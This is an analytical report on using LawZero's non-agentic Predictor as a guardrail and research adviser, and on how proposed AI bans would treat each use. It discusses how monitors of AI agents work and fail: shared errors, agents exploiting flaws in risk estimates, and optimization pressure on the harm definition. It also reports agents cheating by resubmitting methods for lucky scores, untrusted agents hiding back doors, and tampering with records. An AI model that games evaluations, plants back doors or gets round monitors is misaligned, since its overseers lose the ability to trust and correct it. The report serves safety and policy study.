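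The two sides may disagree more about where the goal has to be than about search. Hard discoveries probably do require a search that keeps returning to a goal, but a person or a short program could hold the goal while the Predictor judged each step. Critics would answer that a program that specifies only "find a cure" leaves all the difficult choices to the generator. It is an open question whether a generator can make those choices well without learning goals of its own, and nobody has tested this with a system like Scientist AI.

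*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that training a model to act can make it worse at predicting. It compared language models trained only to continue text with versions that developers had trained further to please human raters. The versions trained to please raters were consistently worse at predicting the next word in articles, websites and even chat transcripts. Further training on the same kinds of text did not bring them back to the original models' level.

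The trained models also repeated themselves. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 on average. Li and colleagues suggest that these fixed phrases act as an outline for a long answer. To follow a plan, a system has to make its own future behaviour predictable, whereas a good predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. They think a model of fixed size may always face a trade-off between planning and prediction.

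The evidence is early, since it covers a few models from 2023 and 2024 and one training method. It also concerns predicting text rather than judging what is true. If the trade-off is real, it supports LawZero's decision to keep the Predictor separate from anything that acts. But it might also mean a generator without goals would be worse at long, coherent work such as a proof. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, with the predictor helping the agent decide what to do.

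### Three ways to divide the work

Laboratories could combine a Predictor with people, ordinary code or agents. To compare the options, suppose a project takes ten weeks without AI. Judgment takes three weeks, writing code takes four, and running experiments takes three, with one week for computing and two for starting jobs and dealing with crashes. These numbers are invented, and real projects vary widely.

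| Arrangement | Who acts | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People act and the Predictor advises | People | 7 weeks | 1.4 times |
| Fixed code runs approved experiments | People write the code, which then runs the experiments | 5 weeks | 2 times |
| An agent acts under the Predictor's checks | The agent, with a week of human review | 2 weeks | 5 times |

**People act on the Predictor's advice.** Alignment researchers proposed something similar before LawZero existed. They wanted to build systems that make people better at research, because they considered training AI as autonomous agents dangerous and counterproductive. A reader objected that the human part of the work would limit the gain, and expected a speedup of less than 50%.

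Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, makes this objection precise. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Judgment takes 30% of the example project. Even if it took no time, the project would be only about 1.4 times faster (1 ÷ 0.7). If judgment still took a week, because the researcher had to phrase her questions and think about the answers, it would be three times faster and the project would be 1.25 times faster.

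But the formula assumes that she does the same experiments as before, and good advice could let her skip some. If half of her coding and experiments turned out to be unnecessary, the remaining seven weeks would shrink to three and a half, and the project would run about 2.9 times faster. The accuracy of the Predictor's forecasts may therefore matter more than its speed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner want such forecasters for their own agents, because serious misbehaviour may appear only in tasks that last for days, which makes each experiment expensive.

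**Fixed code runs approved experiments.** People would write and approve a template, such as training a model on any of 50 datasets with any of 20 settings, which gives 1,000 possible experiments. The code would query the Predictor for the experiment expected to be most informative, run it, add the result to the context and repeat. It could run overnight unattended, but only on experiments within the template.

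This restriction may hinder research less than it seems when researchers already know roughly what works. The agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner were free to invent any method, but 98% of their methods on flattery and 95% on power seeking used the same basic technique. A template built around that technique might have achieved a good part of their success, though nobody has tried this. Such a template would have helped little on the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, where the agents failed because they didn't think of the different kind of experiment they needed.

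**An agent acts, and the Predictor checks its actions as a guardrail.** *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. In a laboratory, the agent would also write the code and respond to unexpected results. This arrangement saves time mostly on the steps that an autonomy ban would be most likely to restrict.

Checks for harm would not be enough to make the research reliable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents produced. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation. Rerunning a program doesn't endanger anyone, so a guardrail that checked only for harm would probably allow it. The Predictor would also have to estimate the probability that an apparent improvement is due to luck.

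More capable agents could cause worse problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent helping to design a future AI system might give the code a back door that people can't detect. The Predictor would have to recognize the back door before the code ran, even though the agent might be a better programmer than anyone whose work appears in the Predictor's data.

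## Guarding other AI systems

When an agent runs experiments, something has to decide which of its commands the laboratory's computers carry out. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduces this decision to whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm. Answering that question requires only a prediction, so the system that answers it doesn't have to be an agent. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) suggested that screening actions this way might be the most important short-term use of Scientist AI for safety.

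Companies already test AI systems before they release them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio thinks the law should require such tests but doesn't consider them sufficient. Nobody can try every situation in advance, so a guardrail would check each action when the agent proposes it.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose an agent asks to install a software package. The people who run the laboratory have defined the harm, H, as an outsider gaining access to their computers this month. As it does before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor for two probabilities of H: *p*₁ if the action goes ahead, and *p*₀ if the scaffold blocks it. The context can include a history of earlier requests. The scaffold then converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts:

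Δ = ln(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)).

If Δ is at or above a threshold that people have set, the scaffold blocks the action. A negative Δ counts as zero.

Bengio and colleagues define this rule for answers, but it can be applied to actions in the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives these results:

| Probability of H if blocked | Probability of H if allowed | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
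| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Block |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.18 | Allow |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Allow |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 0.69 | Block |

A threshold of 0.5 allows any action that multiplies the odds of harm by less than e^0.5, or about 1.65. Because the rule measures relative risk, it allows the action in the third row, which adds ten percentage points of risk, but blocks the one in the last row, which adds almost none.

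Bengio and colleagues limit how close to 0 or 1 the probabilities in such formulas can get. If the lowest allowed value were one in a million, Δ in the last row would be zero. The third row needs a different remedy, such as a second limit on the increase in percentage points.

### Many small risks

Suppose the agent makes ten requests like the one in the second row, and their effects add up. Each contributes 0.18, so the total is about 1.8 and the odds of harm rise about sixfold (e^1.8 ≈ 6). The probability of H rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, although no single request came near the threshold. The scaffold compares each request with the situation that the earlier ones have created, which by the tenth request already carries a risk of about 0.5%.

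This is why the designers also set a limit on total risk, A_safe, and Bengio and colleagues mention several ways to enforce it. If the total limit is 0.5 and ten requests are expected, the scaffold could allow each one 0.05, enough to raise a risk of 0.1% to only 0.105%. All ten requests would then fail. If the scaffold instead kept a running total, the first two requests would pass, and the third would fail because it would bring the total to 0.55. From then on, the agent could take only actions that added very little risk.

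Both methods require knowing how the effects of separate actions combine, which is often unclear. Installing the same faulty package on ten computers may be little riskier than installing it on one, while two steps that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system must determine how the effects combine, but leave the details to future work.

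### A bound from the most worrying plausible theory

The Predictor's answer effectively averages many theories about the world. This average can hide a danger if the Predictor considers the true theory unlikely. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an estimate of harm that would rarely be too low. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If all the members are equally credible, the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm.

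In practice some theories are more credible than others. Suppose there are three theories about the software package:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The package is sound | 0.6 | 1% |
| It has a minor flaw | 0.3 | 5% |
| It has a serious flaw | 0.1 | 40% |

The average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.1%.

One of the paper's methods picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. In this example, that is the serious-flaw theory (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), so the guardrail would use 40% as its estimate of the probability of harm. The paper proves that with enough data this estimate is at least as high as the true probability. However, the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it requires independent observations from a source that never changes. An agent that keeps learning breaks this condition,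 because its changing choices affect what it observes.

Another method doesn't need that condition. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all higher-ranked theories. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. In the example, the three theories have fractions of 1, 0.33 and 0.1. With α at 0.2, the method drops the serious-flaw theory and the estimate is 5%. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three and the estimate is 40%. If the operator blocks anything above 10%, the agent may install the package when α is 0.2 but not when it is 0.05.

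The guarantee depends on *w*, the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × *w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the posterior of the true theory never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that this posterior ever falls below δ × *w* is therefore at most δ. If it never does, it stays above α, which is enough to keep the true theory on the list because the posteriors of any group of theories add up to at most 1.

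The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those considered, with a prior above zero, and that someone can calculate the posteriors. It also requires the guardrail to account for some very improbable theories, one of which will often predict disaster. If *w* is one in 1,000 and the operator wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. A realistic theory of the world would have a far smaller prior. If each bit of length halves the prior, a theory that takes only 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰.

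### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these methods in a simple game with a simulated slot machine. The machine has ten arms, each with some of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features yield rewards. All 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible lists are equally likely at first, and the agent learns about the list from the rewards it receives.

The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, so the agent's aim conflicts with safety. The limit is roughly the average reward players could expect from the best arm. A game lasts at most 25 turns. On each turn, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a set level, and the game ends if no arms are left.

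The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. One guardrail cheated by using the hidden list, which gave it the true probabilities. At strict levels it almost entirely prevented explosions. At a level of 10% they were common, because 25 turns with a 10% risk each give a total risk of

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

A guardrail that used the plain average also prevented explosions at strict levels, but not at looser ones. The results for the method with a list of theories depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so the agent stayed safe but earned very little. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The method that picks a single theory was about as restrictive as the list method with a low α, although the game violated its assumptions.

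The experiment shows the guarantee's drawback more clearly than its benefit. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the guarantee is meaningful only if α is below about one in 1,000, near the end of the range where the guardrail permitted almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent safe behaviour, giving the guardrail evidence against theories that count every action as harmful.

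LawZero's current design is closer to the plain average because it compares the Predictor's own probabilities with a threshold that designers set conservatively. Nobody appears to have published a later test of a LawZero guardrail. LawZero's July 2026 announcement refers to experiments that would test the assumptions of its safety case, but reports no results.

Other researchers have already built guardrails for agents that operate computers. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one that is an existing language model prompted for the task. The model receives the user's request, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The agent gets a short explanation of any refusal and proposes another action.

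An operator could set a risk threshold on probabilities, but not on such labels. However, the "unrelated" label covers harmless projects that an agent starts without being asked. LawZero's formula checks only for harm, so it would let these pass, although people who worry about autonomy would want to know about them. The same benchmark scores guardrails on single actions as well as complete tasks, so LawZero could use it for an early comparison.

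### Defining the harm

Bengio and colleagues think that people should choose H because the choice is a question of values. Ambiguous wording should make the guardrail more cautious. Suppose H is "serious damage to the laboratory's work", and there is a 20% chance that that phrase includes losing a week of results. An action that would certainly lose a week of results then has at least a 20% probability of H.

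Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition, H, doesn't need to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. This answer works well for a system that only releases its own predictions. It is weaker when the guardrail monitors an agent, because the agent's search for ways to finish its task can put optimization pressure on H even if the Predictor never does.

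Comparing the results of allowing and blocking an action also assumes a definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a counterfactual account, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and a causal account, on which it harms her if it causes the harm. LawZero's formula resembles the counterfactual account, which has difficulty when either of two causes would be enough to produce the harm. Suppose two agents are each about to publish the same private medical file. If each guardrail predicts that the other agent will publish, blocking makes no difference to the outcome, so Δ is zero for both agents and both publish the file. Designers could avoid this by checking the two actions together.

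Another difficulty is that the Predictor learns about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues point out that, as long as the records are accurate, no data can separate a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when somebody records it. With a small enough α, the list method would probably keep both theories. The guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful.

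### When blocking is the safe choice

Blocking an action, like withholding an answer, can be unsafe. The risk depends on what the agent has already done. If it is halfway through moving a database to a new computer, blocking the next step could leave both copies unusable. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default, a safe action to take when the proposed one looks too risky. In this case, the default might be to restore the old database.

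Alignment research suits a guardrail fairly well in this respect, since blocking an experiment usually wastes only time and money. Actions that reduce danger are an important exception. If an agent asks to stop a training run that has started to behave strangely, wrongly blocking the request would let the run continue. A laboratory could exempt a few such actions from the check, provided they really are safe.

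### How capable the guardrail must be

When he launched LawZero, Bengio said that any effective safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). In his April 2025 talk, he said that the monitors companies already use are weak and that powerful agents will eventually overrun them. Companies could use their best agents as monitors instead, but those agents might deceive the people who rely on them, which he compared to employing a dishonest prison guard. He wants a monitor with the abilities of the best agents and no goals of its own.

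The requirement is stricter than some tasks need. A simple program can recognise a command that deletes every backup, however capable the agent that issued it. Judging a small change to a training program is much harder, because the harm might appear only in the finished model. In alignment research, the hard cases probably matter most, so the requirement seems reasonable there.

Meeting this requirement would be expensive. As companies release stronger agents, LawZero would need to keep training stronger Predictors, and any delay would leave the agents ahead for a time. Limits on training computation would slow the development of agents, but could also hold back the Predictor. Under the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, a new Predictor might have to monitor older agents trained with more computation than the Predictor was allowed, unless officials granted an exception.

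### Mistakes that both systems share

A guardrail as capable as the agent isn't enough if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a seriously harmful action once in 1,000 actions, and the guardrail misses 5% of harmful actions. If their errors are unrelated, one action in 20,000 is harmful and gets through. But if both systems learned from the same mistaken research that a procedure is safe, the guardrail will tend to fail when the agent does. If it misses 60% of the harmful actions the agent proposes, about one action in 1,700 is harmful and gets through, 12 times as many.

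Honesty doesn't prevent this, since a Predictor can honestly report a false belief. The theorem about dangerous Predictors doesn't cover such errors either. Contextualization might reduce them, because it would make the Predictor treat the mistaken research as a claim, whereas the agent may have learned it as fact. This advantage would be smaller if LawZero built its first guardrail by retraining an existing model from the same family as the agent.

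People who test a guardrail should therefore use harmful actions that the agent has proposed. A hand-written list would probably make the guardrail look better than it is, because it wouldn't concentrate on the mistakes that the guardrail and the agent share. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also list an unsolved problem, which is how to make sure that an agent has not learned to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

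### What is left to guard under a ban

An autonomy ban would remove the systems that most need a guardrail. Most of the proposals would still permit narrow agents and closely supervised agents, as well as many chatbots, which can do harm through conversation alone. On this reading, the guardrail supports the ban by making the permitted systems safer.

It could also make human supervision more than a formality. Suppose a supervised agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and its supervisor has time to study 50. If the Predictor ranks all 2,000 by risk, she can study the 50 it ranks riskiest. She might also stop paying attention to the rest, leaving the agent close to autonomous for 1,950 actions a day. Whoever drafts a ban that requires human direction would have to decide whether this arrangement satisfies it.

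Regulators might also use the Predictor to find violations. An inspector could give it a company's activity logs and ask for the probability that an agent was working without supervision. If the logs show that one person gave 400 approvals in an hour, she spent an average of nine seconds on each, which suggests she read little of what she approved.

Such evidence would rarely be conclusive. Suppose one log in 1,000 comes from an illegal agent, and a pattern is 50 times as common in those logs as in others. A log with this pattern still has only about a 5% chance of coming from an illegal agent. That could justify an inspection, but not a fine. A false alarm would do less damage here than in a guardrail, because it would lead to an unnecessary inspection without interrupting anyone's work.

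### A guardrail as a reason to relax the ban

The other reading is that a working guardrail would weaken the case for a ban. A company could present a guardrail as the security guarantee that Aguirre requires, or as one of the quantitative guarantees that the IDAIS scientists would accept. The 2024 bound has the right form for a quantitative guarantee, but it depends on assumptions that nobody can yet verify for a real agent.

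LawZero's plans fit this reading better. Iulian Serban, who directs its research and development, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems" in LawZero's July 2026 announcement. LawZero's managers described to Patriquin a tool that would attach to existing commercial models, so its likely users include the companies whose agents a ban would stop. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio's longer-term plan is to put scaffolding around the Predictor to make a capable agent of the kind businesses want.

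In November 2026, CBS News reported that Yoshua Bengio wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). But when asked in 2025 how to convince the leading laboratories not to build agents, he answered, "We're not going to be able to do that." He added that only regulation could restrain them, and that developers should have to show that their systems are trustworthy.

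Whether a guardrail reduces harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose companies run agents that take a million actions a day in total, and one action in 100,000 would do serious harm. That is ten harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year. A guardrail that stops 99% of them would let through about 36 a year. If the agents would operate anyway, the guardrail prevents more than 3,600 harmful actions a year. If a ban would otherwise have kept the agents switched off, and governments lift the ban because of the guardrail, it leads to about 36 harmful actions a year that would not have happened.

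Relaxing a ban might still be worthwhile if the agents did enough good, for example by speeding up alignment research, but governments would need to know the guardrail's real failure rate. A guardrail that stopped all 300 harmful actions in a test could still miss up to about 1% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. At ten harmful proposals a day, that could mean the same 36 misses a year. Until LawZero or someone else has run such tests on capable agents, governments have better reason to require guardrails on systems they already permit than to relax a ban because a system has one.

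## Which uses the bans would allow

People might give a Predictor jobs besides guarding agents, and a ban that permits one job may forbid another. The proposals limit what a system does without human direction, its part in making other AI, its capability, and the computation developers use to train it.

The limits on capability and computation apply to the Predictor whatever people ask it. If it complies with them, whether a use is legal depends mostly on who or what acts on the answers and what they build.

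### Explaining a model's behaviour

All of the proposals would permit a researcher to ask the Predictor how probable it is that a model failed a test because it was hiding its abilities. The program only displays a number, such as 20%, which puts it at the lowest of the five levels of autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A ban on self-improvement would not apply, because no model changes. Even the strict condition in *A Narrow Path*, that no AI should improve another, applies only once somebody uses the answer to change a model.

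Whether the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow a use could depend on what the researcher asks the AI. Its first article would commit governments not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. If the researcher asked why a model loses track of long mathematical proofs, a good answer might help someone build a model that reasons much better. The draft's list of restricted research covers improvements to training methods, and an explanation of a failure is not yet an improvement, but an official could still object under the broader first article.

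### Ranking experiments for people to run

Some experiments only test a model. For example, if the Predictor recommends rewording a prompt and the researcher does so, no model is improved, and the proposals treat the experiment the same way as explaining a model's behaviour.

Other experiments involve training a model. Suppose the Predictor ranks five ways of making a model more honest, and a researcher tries the top one. An autonomy ban doesn't apply, because she carries out the experiment herself. The IDAIS red line on self-improvement doesn't forbid the experiment either, since it permits improvements that people approve and assist. Under *A Narrow Path*, the ranking is legal if the improver is whoever changes the parameters or starts the program that changes them, because that is the researcher. It is illegal if an AI counts as improving a model whenever its output contributes to the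 improvement.

The second reading would be very hard to enforce, because it would also cover a chatbot that had explained a statistical formula to her the week before. An inspector would need to know everything she had read. A legislature that wants an enforceable rule has good reason to choose the first reading.

The treaty draft restricts experiments by their size and subject. It doesn't distinguish advice from an AI from advice from a colleague, so using an AI to rank experiments is legal whenever the experiments themselves are.

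### Blocking another system's actions

A guardrail makes thousands of decisions without human approval, but it can only allow an action or block it, and people wrote both options. Mitchell and colleagues would put it at the second of their five levels of autonomy. An autonomy ban that applies only to systems that both plan and act would not cover a guardrail, but a ban on every automatic decision would, along with spam filters and emergency brakes.

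An agent used with a guardrail has to be judged under the bans separately from the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold may query both an untrusted agent and a guardrail, and that the whole system may then be agentic even if the Predictor is not. A company therefore can't make an illegal agent legal by attaching a guardrail to it.

The guardrail's status under the bans could change if it did more than block actions. Some situations call for a safe fallback, such as restoring an old database. If people wrote the fallback in advance, the guardrail would still only choose between two options. But if the Predictor ranked 1,000 possible fallbacks and the scaffold carried out the top-ranked one, the guardrail would become an agent.

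When a Scientist AI blocks an agent's action, the agent's parameters don't change, so this isn't AI improving AI. It would count as that if the company trained the agent's next version on the refusals.

### Scoring outputs that train another model

Developers already use AI systems to score the outputs of other models during reinforcement learning. The Predictor could do this by giving each answer a score equal to the probability that it is true. People would write the code and start the run, but the Predictor's scores would determine the direction of nearly every change to the model being trained. A researcher who read 1,000 answers from a run of 10 million would have checked one in 10,000.

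This clearly violates the condition in *A Narrow Path*, because one AI directly improves another. The run probably complies with the more lenient IDAIS red line, because people approved it and wrote the program, although nobody approved the individual changes. An autonomy ban would probably not apply, since the training program follows fixed instructions.

The treaty draft has no rule against AI scorers. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, so a run with an AI scorer would need approval if it used more than 10²² operations. If the model being trained already existed when the agreement began, the run would be illegal above 10²³.

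There is good reason to be strict about this use, because the model learns to write whatever the Predictor rates highly, including false claims that the Predictor overrates. Even if such claims are rare at first, training makes them more common. The July paper's safety argument covers the Predictor's own training, not that of a model that learns from its scores.

### Advising on a more capable AI

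Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers could use Scientist AI to help build superintelligent systems more safely. A researcher might describe two designs and ask which is more likely to work and which is more likely to escape human control.

An autonomy ban would permit using the Predictor to help design a new AI system, because the Predictor only answers questions. The IDAIS red line on self-improvement would also permit this, as long as people approved the design and built the system themselves, although the finished system could cross other red lines. This result is strange because the AI's advice would be more consequential here than in any of the other uses.

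Bans on superintelligence would forbid the project because people are building a superintelligent system. Under the treaty draft, officials would almost certainly put the design of such a system in the banned part of restricted research. Governments would then have to prevent the design work, whether the advice came from a Predictor or a human expert.

This use might become legal later. Scher and colleagues say one possible condition for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. The people running it would badly need honest advice about which designs are safe.

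It is hard to keep ordinary safety advice from turning into design advice. Wen and colleagues trained a system that predicts which of two methods will score better on benchmarks. The same skill can identify methods that make models more honest and methods that make them more capable. An operator could refuse questions about capability, but some methods improve both honesty and capability.

### Judging steps in an automated research loop

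An automated research loop chooses an experiment, runs it, reads the result and starts again. The Predictor might judge each step, for example by estimating whether an apparent improvement is due to luck. Whether the bans allow the loop depends mainly on what carries out the steps.

An autonomy ban would forbid a loop in which an agent writes and runs its own code, unless regulators accepted a sealed computer as enough of a constraint. Fixed code could instead choose among 1,000 experiments approved by people. That loop writes no new code, so it stays below the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' autonomy scale. But the Predictor's answers would determine which experiment runs next, all night, with nobody watching. Whoever drafts a ban on acting without continuing human direction would have to decide whether approving the list in advance is enough.

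The IDAIS red line on creating new systems applies only to systems at least as capable as their creator. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents trained small open models much weaker than themselves, so the red line would not apply. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 make training data for a slightly more capable model, which would have needed human approval and assistance. The condition in *A Narrow Path* would forbid both.

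Limits on computation would hardly affect such a loop. If each of the study's 1,601 methods took 30 minutes on one H100 chip, together they would take

1,601 × 1,800 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ operations.

That is less than a third of the amount at which the treaty draft would require approval for a single run. Much of the loop's work would also be running existing models, which the limits on training don't cover.

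The table gives the verdict for each use, assuming that the Predictor itself is legal.

| Use | Acting without human direction | AI's part in making AI | Capability | Training computation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's behaviour | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ranking experiments for people | Allowed | Depends on whether advice counts as improving a model | Allowed, unless the experiment aims at superintelligence | Limits apply to the experiment | Dependent on wording |
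| Blocking another system's actions | Allowed, if the guarded system is legal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scoring outputs that train a model | Allowed | Forbidden if no AI may improve another; otherwise depends on human approval and assistance | Depends on the trained model | Limits apply to the run | Dependent on wording |
| Advising on a more capable AI | Allowed | Depends on whether advice counts | Forbidden if the aim is superintelligence | Limits apply if anyone builds it | Forbidden under a superintelligence ban |
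| Judging steps in a research loop | Forbidden with an unrestricted agent; depends on wording with fixed code | Depends on the models the loop trains and on human approval | Depends on the trained models | Small runs allowed | Forbidden with an unrestricted agent; otherwise dependent on wording |

### Whether building the Predictor is AI improving AI

These verdicts assume that LawZero would be allowed to build a Predictor. A self-improvement ban could prevent this, because the Predictor's designers plan to use AI in three parts of building it.

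The first is contextualization. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to read 10 trillion words, so Bengio and colleagues specify an automated process. If LawZero used an existing language model for it, one AI would be preparing training data for another.

LawZero could avoid this with a cruder method. Most text becomes a communication act by default, so a hand-written program could record which words a web page contained on a given date. The program would not count as AI under the definition in *A Narrow Path*, because people wrote its rules. But it would often fail to detect that a page was quoting someone else, or that a character in a novel was speaking.

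The Explainer also helps train the Predictor by supplying statements, most of which nobody would read. Later versions of the Predictor may learn from records of what happened after people used earlier ones.

Whether this is AI improving AI depends on how the ban is worded:

- **"No AI may contribute to improving an AI."** This would forbid all three parts. It would also forbid a company from using a small language model to remove spam from its training data, so it would make much ordinary AI development illegal.
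- **"No AI may create or improve an AI without human approval and assistance."** Under this wording, which is close to the IDAIS red line, building the Predictor is ordinary training as long as people choose the data, check the code and start each run.
- **"No AI may make itself more capable in rounds that build on one another."** This is close to the Institute for Security and Technology's definition of recursive self-improvement. It would permit contextualization, but the other two parts need a closer look.

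The Explainer and the Predictor improve each other, but towards a fixed target, the posterior for one dataset, which limits how much they can improve in one run. That limit could still be very high, because the posterior might contain much that no scientist has noticed in the same data.

Training on records from earlier use removes this limit, because each new dataset has a new posterior. The records would enter only a later training run, so people could approve or refuse the next version at that point. This protection would be weak if the runs were frequent. If a laboratory retrained its Predictor every night, the person approving the versions might soon stop reading the new records. A ban could require a minimum interval between versions and an independent review of each new dataset.

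The treaty draft's rules don't depend on which AI improved which, but they would restrict how LawZero trains its models. Scher and colleagues count data curation, data generation and training algorithms among the methods used to create frontier models. Contextualization and LawZero's training objective are new, so officials would have to add them to the list of permitted methods before LawZero could train a large Predictor.

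The research itself might also be illegal if it produced much more capable general-purpose systems. The draft restricts that kind of advance, and officials could stop LawZero from publishing it. Bengio and colleagues claim only that a Predictor could retain what a standard language model learns, with the same architecture, data and computation. A method that did no more than match existing ones should remain legal.

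### Limits on capability and computation

A cap on capability is a problem for a guardrail only if the agents it monitors exceed the cap. If governments kept every system below human level in most fields, a guardrail would not need to be superhuman. A research adviser might still exceed the cap, because its purpose is to provide knowledge that the people who consult it lack.

The treaty draft's definition of superintelligence is harder to apply, because it includes the ability to carry out humanity's destruction. A Predictor can't act, so its developer could argue that it will never qualify. But the definition concerns the level of thinking that would make such destruction possible, and a short script could turn good enough predictions into actions. Regulators would probably have to judge the Predictor by what people could do with it.

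The limits on computation cause a more immediate conflict. If a Predictor needs as much computation as a standard language model of similar ability, a guardrail as capable as the best agents needs a training run about as large as theirs. Scher and colleagues estimate the training computation of several open models from 2024 and 2025. Companies rarely publish these figures for their flagship models, so the table also includes a calculation of how much computation a large data centre could perform, using the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

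| Limit or training run | Operations | Multiple of the draft's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required under the treaty draft | 10²² | 0.01 |
| Ban under the treaty draft | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 770 |
| Aguirre's example of a cap | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

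Aguirre's cap would allow LawZero to train a Predictor on the scale of the data-centre example. Under the treaty draft, however, LawZero's guardrail might have to monitor older agents trained with hundreds of times more computation than LawZero would be allowed to use.

Better methods would close this gap slowly. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, it would take about six years for a run of 10²⁴ to match what a run of 7.7 × 10²⁶ can do today (3⁶ is 729). The draft restricts the research that produces this progress, so it would probably take longer.

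A research adviser could manage with less, since the model that Mule and colleagues fine-tuned to choose between research ideas had only 8 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each word or part of a word, training a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion of them would take

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

The draft allows that with approval. But a Predictor must also learn from the Explainer's statements, and if this doubled the computation, the training run would exceed the ban's limit.

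LawZero could instead retrain an existing model, using up to 10²³ operations. This would be the easiest way to build a strong guardrail under the treaty draft, because the model would keep most of the ability it gained from the earlier, much larger training run. However, the July paper's safety argument would not cover a Predictor built this way, so the draft would give LawZero a reason to build a less trustworthy version of its system.

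A low limit on computing power might also make a Predictor less safe, while making other systems safer. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. Nobody has yet tested this by training Predictors of different sizes.

### What an inspector could check

Consequence invariance is hard to verify from a Predictor's answers, but Bengio and colleagues believe developers could write a training objective that has the property by definition. An inspector would therefore learn more from reading the training code than from questioning the finished Predictor.

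In the training code, an inspector would check that nothing in the objective depends on what happens after release, and that the rule for choosing a checkpoint uses only the fixed data. If LawZero splits its objective into two terms, she could look for the instruction that stops forecasts from changing the Predictor's account of the past. LawZero might run different code from the code it shows her. The treaty draft lets inspectors repeat declared work and compare the results, so she could rerun a random part of the training from a saved checkpoint.

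She could record a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training and check afterwards that nobody had added anything. She could also examine a sample for claims that the contextualization program had mistaken for facts. Even if she found none in 3,000 random records, the error rate could be as high as about 0.1%, or 10 million mistakes in a dataset of 10 billion records.

The scaffold is ordinary code, so its rules for releasing answers and choosing between them are readable. Bengio and colleagues accept rules based on fixed tests, calibration on the training data and predicted harm. A rule that favored answers that kept customers subscribed would not qualify.

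Query logs would show a pattern if somebody used the Predictor as an agent. The software-repair script would query it about 1,000 possible actions, all with the same goal, then wait for something to change and query it about 1,000 more. A researcher asks fewer and more varied questions. A careful offender could hide the pattern by spreading the queries over many accounts, so inspectors would need to know who owned each account.

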